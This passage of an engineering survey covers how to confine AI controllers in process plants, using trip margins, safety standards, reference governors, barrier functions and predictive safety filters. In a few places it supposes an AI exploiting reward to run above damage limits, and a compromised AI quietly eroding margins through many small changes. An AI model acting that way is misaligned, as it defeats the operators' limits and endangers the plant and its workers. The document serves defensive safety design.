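A plant has several limits on the same variable, one inside the other. HSE asks for adequate margins between them and lists instrument accuracy and speed of response among the factors that determine whether a trip will work. Engineers can calculate the margins by starting from the outermost limit and working inwards.

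A reactor vessel might, for example, have a design temperature of 200 °C. In laboratory tests, a side reaction begins above 180 °C. The vessel's cooling system may not be able to control that reaction, so the safe operating limit is 180 °C. In the worst upset the team has identified, the temperature rises by 4 °C per minute. After the sensor reading reaches the trip setting, the valves and emergency cooling take two minutes to stop the rise, and the temperature climbs another 8 °C. The sensor may also read 2 °C low, so the trip setting can be at most 180 − 8 − 2 = 170 °C.

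| Limit | Temperature | Allowance below the limit above it |
|---|---|---|
| Design limit | 200 °C | |
| Safe operating limit | 180 °C | Set by the side reaction |
| Trip | 170 °C | 8 °C for response time, 2 °C for sensor error |
| Alarm | 158 °C | 8 °C for the operator, 4 °C for disagreement between sensors |
| Highest setpoint | 150 °C | 4 °C for normal swings, 4 °C for disagreement between sensors |

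The alarm sounds 8 °C below the trip temperature, which gives the operator at least ten minutes if the temperature rises by no more than 0.8 °C per minute. In the worst upset, the temperature rises 8 °C in two minutes, which is too little time to rely on an operator to diagnose and correct a fault. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) should therefore give the alarm no credit in that scenario.

The 4 °C allowance between sensors covers the case in which one reads 2 °C low and the other 2 °C high. All the settings also have to lie within the range of the instruments. At Texas City, the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and the gauge could no longer measure the level.

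The AI's envelope ends at the temperature in the bottom row, 50 °C below the design limit. Owners who want to run the reactor hotter and produce more can use some of that margin if they improve the equipment. If faster valves cut the trip's response time from two minutes to one, the trip, the alarm and the highest setpoint can each rise by 4 °C. Raising only the setpoint would cause more alarms and trips.

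### Limits for slow damage

Some limits protect equipment from damage that develops over months. The American Petroleum Institute covers them in Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (second edition, 2021). An integrity operating window is a set of limits on process variables that affect the condition of pipes and fixed equipment.

Caserta (2020), in *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management*, describes three levels:

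| Level | Damage if the plant exceeds the limit | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rapid deterioration | Hours to days |
| Standard | Faster deterioration if the deviation lasts for a specified period | Weeks to months, or until the next major shutdown |
| Informational | None at once; engineers track the variable for slow damage | Long term |

For a furnace tube, the critical limit might be the metal temperature at which the tube could burst within a day, and the standard limit might be a lower temperature at which corrosion accelerates. Caserta notes that a plant within its windows should deteriorate predictably, though not necessarily slowly.

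A standard limit depends on time as well as temperature, so the clipping rule cannot enforce it properly. Suppose a pipe loses 0.1 mm of metal a year within its window and 1 mm a year above it. One month above the window removes about as much metal as ten months of normal operation. Operators may exceed the limit for a day during an upset, but an AI that is rewarded more for hotter operation may stay above it whenever the code allows. The program therefore needs to add up the time above the limit, and someone has to decide how much to allow between inspections.

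Crossing a critical limit leaves little time to consult a specialist, so these limits belong among the alarms and trips. Informational limits mostly concern engineers, but they can show an AI's slow side effects. If iron in the waste water starts to rise a month after a new controller takes over, the controller may be corroding the plant even though every temperature stays in range.

### A rate limit from process safety time

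A trip has to be complete within the process safety time, which is the time between the failure and the hazardous event. Many engineers allow only half of that time for the trip, to leave room for errors in the estimate. In a conventional design, the process safety time depends on the plant and its equipment, but a rate limit on the controller can lengthen it.

Consider a tank whose level stays constant when the inlet valve is at a certain position. Call the valve's distance from that position the offset, v. The level h changes at K times the offset:

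dh/dt = Kv

A faulty controller starts to open the valve at its maximum rate R, so after t seconds the offset is Rt. If a trip or an operator stops the excess flow after τ seconds, the level has risen by

Δh = ½KRτ²

This must not exceed the margin M between the starting level and the safe operating limit, so

R ≤ 2M / (Kτ²)

With K = 0.02% of level per second for each percent of offset, τ = 60 seconds and M = 10%, R may be at most 0.28% per second. The valve in the earlier clipping example is limited to 12 percentage points per minute (0.2% per second), so it would meet this requirement. At that rate, it would take 71 seconds to use up the margin.

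The permitted rate depends on the square of the response time. If the response takes two minutes instead of one, R has to fall to 0.07% per second. The result is also sensitive to other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28% per second |
| The level gauge may read 2% low | 0.22% per second |
| The excess flow stops only as the valve returns at the same limited rate | 0.14% per second |
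| The valve is already 5% too far open when the fault begins | 0.11% per second |

The third row is easy to overlook. After 60 seconds at 0.28% per second, the valve is almost 17% too far open. If the same rate limiter applies when the valve closes, closing takes another 60 seconds, and the level rises by a further 10% in that time. Engineers can avoid this by giving the trip a separate shut-off valve.

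### Adding a cap on the total offset

A cap D on the offset stops the valve from opening further after D/R seconds. The level keeps rising, but at a constant speed. If the valve reaches the cap before the response arrives, the total rise is

Δh = KD(τ − D / (2R))

For the same tank, a tighter cap allows a faster valve:

| Cap on the offset | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| 17% or more | 0.28% per second |
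| 12% | 0.33% per second |
| 10% | 0.5% per second |
| 9% | 1% per second |
| 8.3% or less | Any rate |

With the cap set at 8.3%, even an instant jump to the cap uses no more than the 10% margin in 60 seconds. The controller can therefore react quickly to small disturbances, whereas a rate limit of 0.28% per second would slow its response.

The cap also limits the rise in level better than the rate limit does when the response is late. If the response takes 120 seconds instead of 60, a valve that ramps at 0.28% per second without a cap raises the level by 40%, four times the margin, while a valve that jumps to an 8.3% cap raises it by 20%.

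But the cap also limits how large a disturbance the program can correct. If the outflow falls so far that the valve should close by 12% and the program allows only 8.3%, the tank keeps filling. The program must also measure the cap from the current balancing position. If it uses an old one, the real offset may be larger than the calculation assumes. Both formulas also depend on K staying the same.

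### Whether a limiter counts as a protection layer

If a risk calculation credits a limiter with making overflows less frequent, the owner may not have to pay for a more reliable trip. IEC 61511 lets analysts credit a function in the basic control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers likewise uses a failure probability of 0.1 for the control system in its tables for layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and only if the control system is not associated with the initiating event.

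Under the same clause, an analyst can credit two independent layers within the control system in one scenario if the control system did not start the event, but only one if it did. An AI that writes setpoints is in practice part of the control system, so after an AI fault a cautious analyst would credit either the limiter or a control-system alarm, but not both.

To receive any credit, the limiter must be independent of the AI. It has to run on a different controller, keep its own record of the last command sent, and hold its limits where the AI cannot change them. Someone has to test it regularly by sending commands it should reject or clip. A backup processor does not provide this independence, because it usually runs the same program and would make the same mistake. Kenexis stresses that "hot standby", in which a second processor waits to take over, is not redundancy in the sense of the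 standard.

The limiter must also prevent the hazardous event by itself. The limits calculated above only delay the tank's overflow, because any positive offset eventually fills it. A limit can be sufficient for a process that settles at a new value. For example, a cap on fuel prevents a furnace from overheating if the furnace, at its maximum permitted fuel flow, settles below its safe operating limit in every credible condition. Kenexis gives the example of minimum fire on a fired heater, where a minimum fuel flow can keep the burners alight when a controller commands the valve to close too far.

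When a limiter only delays a hazard, the trip may depend on the limiter to work. Suppose the tank's trip needs 60 seconds to take effect, and without the limiter the faulty controller could open the valve 50% too far in ten seconds. The level would rise by 55% before the trip took effect, so in this scenario the trip works only if the limiter does. If the limiter fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred, the tank is left unprotected about 11 times in a hundred. An analyst who used only the trip's failure probability of 0.01 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

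It is safer to design the trip for the fastest movement the valve hardware allows, and to treat the limiter as a way to avoid trips. If no trip can act fast enough, engineers can fit a slower actuator or build the limiter into the protection system, where it must meet the required SIL.

### Functional-safety standards on AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives. The software tables in its current edition, from 2010, mark the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. They do not otherwise address learned controllers.

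ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright. It also explains that learning during operation is a problem because the system gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I with existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The report, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) reproduces in full, separately grades how the AI is used:

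| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system |
| B | A tool for developing the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside it and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

The example for level C is an AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, which includes a learned controller that can push a reactor towards its trip. At level C, a class III system has no accepted route to approval, and the AI may learn only before it goes into use. At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for all three classes, and the AI may also learn during operation.

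Owners therefore have a strong reason to argue for level D. To support that argument, they would need an independent trip and evidence that the limiter keeps demands on the trip within the number assumed in the safety analysis. They would need that evidence because the AI can still cause more demands even when the trip is independent.

TR 5469 supports using a non-AI supervisor to confine the AI's commands, but warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter. It also says that limits calculated only from the supervisor's current inputs are unsuitable for most plants with slow dynamics, because such a plant may already be heading for an unsafe state that a new command cannot prevent in time.

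ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. The German project notice for its first part, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The second category would include a limiter or trip around a learned controller. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

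A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. The project page for the main part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists it as still in development, with voting scheduled to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment under the same title applied the main part to class I software and, together with TS 22440, to class II, but not to class III. The new edition may therefore still offer no way to approve a large neural network for use in a trip system.

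### The AI as an untrusted controller

No standard can yet certify most learned controllers, so engineers can assume that the AI will sometimes issue the worst command its envelope allows, and design the plant to survive it. Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, argues for this approach in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026). In his view, risk comes from an AI's authority rather than its capability.

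Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but never change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. He is particularly concerned about a compromised system making many small, individually plausible changes that together use up the plant's margin. These restrictions protect against this even if nobody detects the deception, provided the trip uses its own sensors.

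The weakness of this approach is that it can make the plant depend more on its trip system. HSE requires designers to consider how failures of an ordinary control system raise the demand on the protection system. It classes a protection system as low-demand only if the system has to act no more than once a year.

Suppose a trip becomes stuck about once in 50 years, and nobody notices until the annual test or the next demand. On average it fails one demand in a hundred when demands are rare. If nothing else intervenes, the frequency of accidents depends on the controller as follows:

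| The controller needs the trip | Accident about once in |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1,000 years |
| Once a year | 140 years |
| Once a month | 55 years |

If the trip is needed once a month but tested only once a year, almost every hidden failure of the trip leads to an accident before the annual test would reveal it. Each successful trip also forces a shutdown and restart, and restarts are themselves risky.

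Engineers therefore still need to measure an untrusted controller's failure rate. They can count trips, alarms and commands that the limiter changed, and withdraw the AI's authority when the count exceeds the number assumed in the safety analysis. Counting changed commands gives earlier warning than counting trips, because most bad commands never cause a trip.

Good early results prove little about rare failures. If dangerous failures occur at random, T years without one show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T per year. One year without a failure is therefore consistent with a rate of up to three a year. Supporting the usual LOPA figure of one failure in ten years would take 30 years without a failure, or three years at ten plants with the same controller and similar conditions. Until such records exist, the analyst has to assume a higher failure rate for the AI, and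 the plant has to pay for the extra protection.

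## Limits that change with the state of the plant, 1990s to 2026

A cap on a command suits only the plant states for which an engineer calculated it. In the tank example, a valve offset at the 8.3% cap used up a 10% margin in the 60 seconds before the excess flow stopped. The same formula gives a cap of 33% when the level is 40% below its limit, and 1.7% when it is 2% below. A fixed cap of 8.3% is therefore a quarter of what the formula allows in the first case and five times what it allows in the second.

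Since the 1990s, control engineers have developed safety filters that recalculate the permitted commands from the state of the plant at every control step.

### Invariant sets and safe commands

A command that keeps a plant within its safe operating limits now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

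The unstable reactor from the discussion of rate limits shows how. Its temperature excess x depends on the extra cooling c, which is at most 1 °C per minute:

dx/dt = 0.1x − c

Suppose the safe operating limit is an excess of 15 °C. At an excess of 12 °C, the reactor is within that limit, but full cooling can hold an excess of at most 10 °C.

The states with an excess of 10 °C or less form an invariant set, a set of plant states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the plant inside the set for ever. In each state, the safe commands are those that leave the plant inside the set at the next step. If the controller changes the cooling once a minute, the equation gives these limits:

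| Temperature excess | Safe extra cooling, in °C per minute |
|---|---|
| 9 °C or less | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 9.5 °C | At least 0.47 |
| 9.8 °C | At least 0.79 |
| 10 °C | Only 1 |
| More than 10 °C | Even 1 is too little |

Constant full extra cooling is the only fixed setting that is safe in every state of the set. A limit that depends on the state restricts the AI only when the excess passes 9 °C.

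The table assumes an exact model, cooling that responds instantly, and no disturbances. If unexpected heat could raise the temperature by up to 0.2 °C per minute, the invariant set would end at 8 °C instead of 10 °C, because the same cooling would have to remove that heat too.

An engineer can find the largest invariant set by hand for a system with one variable, but the calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous variables. Practical filters therefore usually work with a smaller or simpler set.

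### Reference governors

A reference governor sits between whoever chooses the setpoints, such as an operator or an AI, and the control loops that already run the plant. At step k it receives a requested setpoint r_k and sends the loops

v_k = v_(k−1) + κ(r_k − v_(k−1))

The governor applies a fraction κ of the requested setpoint change, from 0, which keeps the loops at their previous setpoint, to 1, which lets the whole change through. It predicts what the plant would do if the new setpoint then stayed constant, and picks the largest κ for which the prediction stays within every limit.

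Suppose a reactor is steady at 140 °C, its limit is 152 °C, and its temperature loop overshoots by half the size of any step. An AI requests 150 °C, which is below the limit, but the temperature would peak at 155 °C. The governor sets κ to 0.8 and sends 148 °C, so the peak is exactly 152 °C. It passes on the other two degrees once it predicts that the temperature will stay within the limit.

The governor accepted the previous setpoint only after predicting that the plant could hold it safely for an unlimited time, so it can always fall back on that setpoint. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016) explain in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* that predicting a finite number of steps is enough if the loops are stable and the final resting point lies slightly inside the limits. When the limits are linear, the governor finds the maximum κ each one allows by simple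 division and uses the smallest. This needs far less computing than full model predictive control.

An early version multiplied the requested setpoint itself by κ. Researchers abandoned it because it could oscillate.

With several setpoints, a single κ scales all the changes together, so a request to raise fuel and air in proportion stays in proportion. Clipping each setpoint separately can change the proportion. But with a single κ, one setpoint near a limit holds back all the others. A variant called the command governor chooses each setpoint separately, which can make the plant respond faster but does not preserve the proportion unless the engineer adds it as a constraint.

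The guarantee requires stable loops that behave as the linear model predicts, a governor that starts from a setpoint known to be safe, and disturbances that stay within bounds the engineer has already subtracted from the limits. Real plants are nonlinear, so a common workaround is to treat the gap between the model and the plant as a constant disturbance. According to Garone and colleagues, this has been very useful in some applications, but it does not guarantee that the governor will always have a safe setpoint to send.

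### Argonne's reactor simulation

In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022) at Argonne National Laboratory tested a reference governor on a simulated reactor. The reactor produces 320 megawatts of heat from fuel pebbles cooled by molten fluoride salt, and a second salt loop carries the heat away.

One of the plant's three PID controllers regulated the reactor's power, and the other two used the pumps to hold the core's inlet and outlet temperatures. The researchers first reduced power by 40% at 5% per minute without a governor. The core temperatures stayed within 1 °C of their normal values, but no actuator was left to control the second salt loop. At the heat exchanger between the two salt loops, the second salt's temperature fell by about 2.2 °C at the inlet and rose by about 6.0 °C at the outlet.

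These changes are small, but a plant that follows demand might repeat them every day. Salt also corrodes metal at a rate that depends strongly on temperature. The researchers therefore added a governor that could adjust the power setpoint, with three limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Effect in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary inlet temperature | At least 428.23 °C, then 427.98 °C after 700 seconds | Stopped the power reduction twice |
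| Secondary outlet temperature | At most 474.43 °C | None, because the temperature never reached it |
| Change in the power setpoint | At most 16 megawatts (5%) per minute | Applied throughout |

The governor first stopped the power reduction after about 347 seconds, while the inlet temperature was still above its limit. A change in power takes time to affect the second salt loop, so the temperature kept falling and settled close to the limit. A governor that checked only the current temperature would have stopped the reduction too late.

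After 700 seconds the researchers lowered the temperature limit by 0.25 °C to test whether the governor could apply a new limit during a manoeuvre. The governor immediately resumed the power reduction, within the rate limit, and later stopped it again. The temperature limit kept the reactor above the power that the operators had requested.

The governor made these predictions with a linear model that the researchers had fitted to 22 simulated manoeuvres. The model included three groups of the fission products that emit delayed neutrons. No instrument measures these products directly, so another program estimated them from the reactor's power.

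The team then added random errors of up to about 0.5 °C to the temperature readings. The governor kept an extra margin of that size and so allowed less of the power reduction. The margin is almost a quarter of the 2.2 °C change the governor was supposed to limit, so more accurate thermometers would have given the plant noticeably more freedom to change power.

The test shows that a governor can account for a plant's delays, but it covered only one planned manoeuvre, and both the model and the simulated plant came from the same software. The model was also fixed, and Dave and colleagues warn that it could become inaccurate over weeks or months as fuel burns up and deposits build up in the equipment. They did not intend the governor to replace the protection system.

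Newer designs try to handle imperfect models. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) adds a governor to an adaptive controller. At each step, the governor searches for the setpoint closest to the requested one while keeping the predicted outputs and commands within their limits over a fixed period. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) builds its governor from recorded data and includes an explicit allowance for the model's error.

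### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach the edge of its safe set. The engineer chooses a function B of the plant's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then requires

dB/dt ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, B may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

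The filter sends the command u that satisfies this condition and is closest to the AI's proposal:

minimise (u − u_AI)²

subject to dB/dt ≥ −αB and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

In the tank, let B be the margin, the distance between the level and its upper limit. Let u be the net inflow, measured in percent of valve opening as before. The margin shrinks at Ku per second, so the condition becomes

u ≤ αB / K

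With K = 0.02 and α = 0.02 per second, the maximum permitted net inflow in percent equals the remaining margin in percent. With a 5% margin, for example, the filter reduces an AI command for 12% net inflow to 5% but passes a command for 3% unchanged.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. His condition applied only at the edge of the set, where dB/dt must not be negative. The modern condition applies everywhere, so it slows the plant gradually as it nears the edge. If noise or a modelling error pushes the plant slightly outside the set, B becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise.

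If several actuators affect the same limit, the filter has to divide the correction among them. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact way to divide it for a single safety condition. The algorithm first calculates the correction as if no actuator had a limit. It then sets any actuator that would pass its limit to that limit and divides the rest of the correction among the others. With n actuators this takes at most n rounds, provided the AI's original commands were within the actuators' limits. If they were not, clipping them before the filter can change how it divides the correction, so the paper gives a second algorithm for that case.

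The program can also check whether any safe command exists. It sets every actuator to the permitted value that most helps meet the condition, and if that combination fails, no other will pass. Ordinary optimisation software may stop without showing whether the problem had no solution or the software failed to find one. Operators need to know which, because the plant has run out of control authority only if there was no solution.

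The barrier guarantee assumes that the model is accurate, that each command has a proportional effect, and that every state in the set has at least one command that satisfies the condition. The command must also directly affect the rate at which B changes. Otherwise, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the basic condition cannot restrict the command, and engineers need more complicated versions of it. A slow valve causes this problem because the controller can immediately change only how fast the valve moves, which alters the flow first and the level later.

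### Room for recovery

A rate limit slows a faulty controller, but it also slows the correction. Suppose the net inflow is u and the controller can reduce it only at a rate R. The inflow takes u/R seconds to reach zero and averages u/2 during that time, so the level still rises by

Δh = Ku² / (2R)

With K = 0.02, R = 0.28% per second and u = 10%, the level rises by about 3.6% over 36 seconds. The filter can therefore permit a net inflow of 10% only when the level is at least that far below the limit.

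| Net inflow | Room needed if the valve closes at 0.28% per second | Room needed if it closes at 2% per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 2% |

A filter that ignores the rate limit can run out of safe commands. If an engineer raises α from 0.02 to 0.1 per second to let the tank fill faster, the filter permits a net inflow of five times the margin, or 10% when the margin is 2%. One second later the level has risen by 0.2%, and the barrier condition allows at most 9%. But the rate limit allows nothing below 9.72%, so no command satisfies both. Even if the valve then closes as fast as it can, the level passes its limit by about 1.8%.

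Autenrieb and colleagues warn that their test can show that a safe command exists now, but not that one will exist a second later.

With α = 0.02, the condition never requires the valve to close faster than αu, which is 0.2% per second at a net inflow of 10%. The filter therefore works within the rate limit for net inflows up to 14%. The drawback is that the tank fills more slowly as it approaches its level limit.

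The engineer can avoid this trade-off by including the recovery room in the barrier function. While the net inflow is positive,

B = h_max − h − Ku² / (2R)

When the valve closes at its maximum rate, the rising level takes up room exactly as fast as the falling inflow reduces the room that must be reserved, so B stays constant. The filter can therefore always keep B from falling by closing the valve at that rate, as long as K and R are correct and no disturbance adds to the inflow.

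An aircraft simulation showed the same conflict between tuning and rate limits. In *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter kept the angle between the wing and the airflow below 15 degrees when the requested angle was 20 degrees. With an aggressive setting, the control surface reached its maximum speed and the filter nearly had no solution. A gentler setting kept the same angle limit without reaching that speed.

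A good reason to make limits looser in the safe direction is that the plant then needs less room to recover. If the inlet valve may open at only 0.28% per second but close at 2%, a fault still develops slowly, while the room needed to recover at a net inflow of 10% falls from 3.6% to 0.5%. Autenrieb and colleagues' method accepts separate limits for increases and decreases.

But the safe direction can change with the state. When the tank is nearly empty, the valve has to open to protect it, and the slow opening rate then requires a 3.6% margin above the lower limit. A better rule would restrict movement away from the balancing position and allow faster movement back towards it. The faster rate still has to be gentle enough for the equipment. For example, a boiler drum at high pressure may have to cool more slowly than it heats, even when cooling seems the safe direction.

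Disturbances can also increase the room needed. If the outflow could suddenly drop by 4 percentage points, a net inflow of 10% would become 14%, and the room needed would almost double to 7%. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives a way to check in advance that the actuators have enough authority, using limits on how fast the disturbance can change, on the model's error and on the actuators. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) identifies starting states from which its filter always has a safe command available, but only for linear systems.

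### Predictive safety filters

Finding a good barrier function for a complicated plant can be difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids this by looking for a backup plan at every control step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that works as follows:

1. It receives the AI's command and uses a model to search for a series of commands over the next N steps.
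2. The series must respect every limit and end in a small set of states where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe.
3. Among the series that qualify, the filter picks the one whose first command is closest to the AI's proposal, and sends that command.
4. If no series qualifies, the filter continues the last valid plan. When that plan ends, the simple controller takes over.

The filter uses the same kind of prediction as model predictive control, but it only has to find a way back to safety, which is often easier than running the plant well. The final set can also be small, such as a region around a well-understood steady state.

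In the tank, the simplest backup plan is to close the valve at its maximum rate until the inflow matches the outflow, then hold it there. At a net inflow of 10%, this takes 36 seconds. A filter that plans only 20 seconds ahead could not finish the plan if the net inflow were above about 5.6%, so it would block larger inflows even when the tank was almost empty. The planning period has to be at least as long as the slowest recovery the plant may need.

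The basic version assumes the model is perfect in a known region and keeps the plant inside that region. A second version works with an uncertain model. It leaves wider margins for later steps in the plan, where the prediction is less certain, and guarantees safety only with a probability that the engineer chooses. It was tested on a simulated pendulum.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even small differences between the model and the plant can make such a filter fail. It adds a second calculation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. The plant may exceed its limits in the meantime.

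The safety of a backup plan also depends on how well the engineer understands the hazard. A filter at Longford could have accepted restarting the flow of warm oil as a safe plan if its model had left out the metal becoming brittle.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists what a working filter needs besides a correct calculation: recent estimates of the plant's state with known errors, an answer before the control deadline, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. For example, if the tank's level reading is ten seconds old and the net inflow is 10%, the real level is 2% higher than the value the filter uses.

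Several other filters use backup plans. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them by the set of states in which each does not change the original controller's actions. A larger set means the filter interferes less.

### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not make a learned controller perform worse, although many researchers had expected it to. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands and learns from a numerical reward. If the filter is good enough, the program can ignore safety, train with the filter in place, and eventually perform as well as the best controller that never breaks a safety limit.

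The theorem requires a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would take the plant out of its largest invariant set and changes no others. Training must start inside that set, the reward must be bounded, and the behaviour of the plant and the filter must not change. The learning method must also reliably find the best controller in an ordinary problem of the same kind. The plant must use the same filter in operation as in training.

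The comparison is with the best safe controller, so an unsafe controller might still earn more reward. An overcautious filter can also reduce performance. For example, the tank filter that planned only 20 seconds ahead would prevent any controller from filling an empty tank quickly.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs per method. In one task the car drove to a goal while avoiding pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. They compared two filters with two standard training methods that had no filter:

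| Method | Safety violations during training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre | None | Equal to or better than the methods without a filter |
| Filter that uses a learned estimate of safety | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Equal to or better than the methods without a filter |
| No filter | Most | Equal at best |

On the circle task, the filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre also sped up training, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

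That filter had the advantage that a stopped car is safe, and few plants have a comparable safe state. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, and a chemical reactor may keep heating up after its feed stops. The learned filter did not need a known safe state, but small errors in its estimate let some unsafe commands through. The results therefore support the theorem but do not show that anyone can build a nearly perfect filter for a plant.

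### Many proposals, one safe command

Filters that send the closest safe command can hide information from the learning program. Suppose the filter permits a net inflow of at most 10%. If the AI proposes 12% on one occasion and 90% on another, the tank receives 10% both times. The results and rewards are the same, so the program cannot learn that 12% was nearly right and 90% was far off.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many learning programs improve a command by estimating how a slight change in it would affect the reward. Between 12% and 90% the reward does not change, so the estimated slope is zero and does not move the command towards the permitted range.

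During training, developers can treat the filter as part of the plant, so that the program learns only from the results. Or they can make it the last step of the controller and calculate how each change in the proposal would change the filtered command. In theory, both arrangements have the same best solution. When the filter is part of the controller, the calculated change is always zero in the direction the filter blocks. When it is part of the plant, the program has to learn from data that changes in that direction have no effect, and errors in what it has learned may still leave a slope for training to follow.

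The researchers compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering around obstacles, and running a building's energy system. The arrangements gave identical results for a learning method that picks its commands partly at random. For a method that always picks the same command in the same state, the version with the filter inside the controller did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum. Several of its training runs never settled on a good solution.

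A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter changes a command:

penalty = w(u_AI − u_sent)²

In the tank, the penalty is then 4w for a proposal of 12% and 6,400w for a proposal of 90%, so the program can learn which is closer to an allowed value. With this kind of correction, the filter inside the controller could match or beat the filter outside it, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

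The weight w has to be chosen carefully, because large values made the pendulum controller much worse in some tests. On the steering task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, the penalties slightly reduced the performance of the partly random method. A refinery that runs where several limits meet faces a similar conflict, because a controller that varies its commands while learning would often trigger the penalty there and might settle at a less profitable point.

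Action aliasing does not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the learning method eventually finds the best controller. Markgraf and colleagues show why some methods may not find it in practice.

After training, a controller that learned without a penalty may keep proposing 90% because the filter has always turned it into 10%. If an operator bypasses the filter, the valve starts to move towards 90%. The controller is also harder to monitor, because a count of changed commands is no longer a useful early warning when the filter changes commands all day.

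### Learning the filter as well

Most of these methods need a model or a simulator before training starts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reduces that requirement by training a model, a filter and a controller together, starting with some data from the system and a definition of failure. The filter learns to avoid predicted failures and states where the model is uncertain. As the controller collects more data, the model becomes reliable in more states and the filter allows more commands.

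On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot walk, this method caused at most a hundredth as many failures during training as established methods. But its safety goal covers only a limited period and allows a small chance of failure, and that goal carries over to the real system only where the learned model is accurate.

A plant's ordinary records contain few emergencies, so a filter trained on them would probably confine the controller to familiar conditions. That is a sensible default, but a disturbance can still push the plant into a state the records do not cover. The filter would then have to compute a recovery command using the least reliable part of its model.

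## Learned controllers in cooling, chemical and thermal power plants, 2016 to 2026

Learned controllers in real plants have mostly had simpler protection than these filters: fixed ranges, a second check on site, and a conventional controller ready to take over. The cooling of Google's data centres is a well-known early case.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to data centre cooling equipment, and human operators carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

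By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of commands would affect energy use. The program discarded commands whose effects it could not predict with confidence or that broke the operators' list of limits. It sent the best remaining combination to the site, where the local control system checked the commands against its own limits.

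If the AI broke a limit, the site switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. Gamble and Gao did not publish the ranges or maximum rates, but they explain that Google deliberately kept the AI to a narrow operating range, accepted smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later.

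The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. This comparison with the past cannot separate the AI's effect from other changes at the sites. The published curve is a twelve-month running average but spans less than a year, so its early points must either cover less than twelve months or include time before the AI took control. If they include that earlier time, the averaging would explain part of the increase in savings.

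### Two commercial chiller plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues next applied the method to two plants that cooled commercial buildings, working with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

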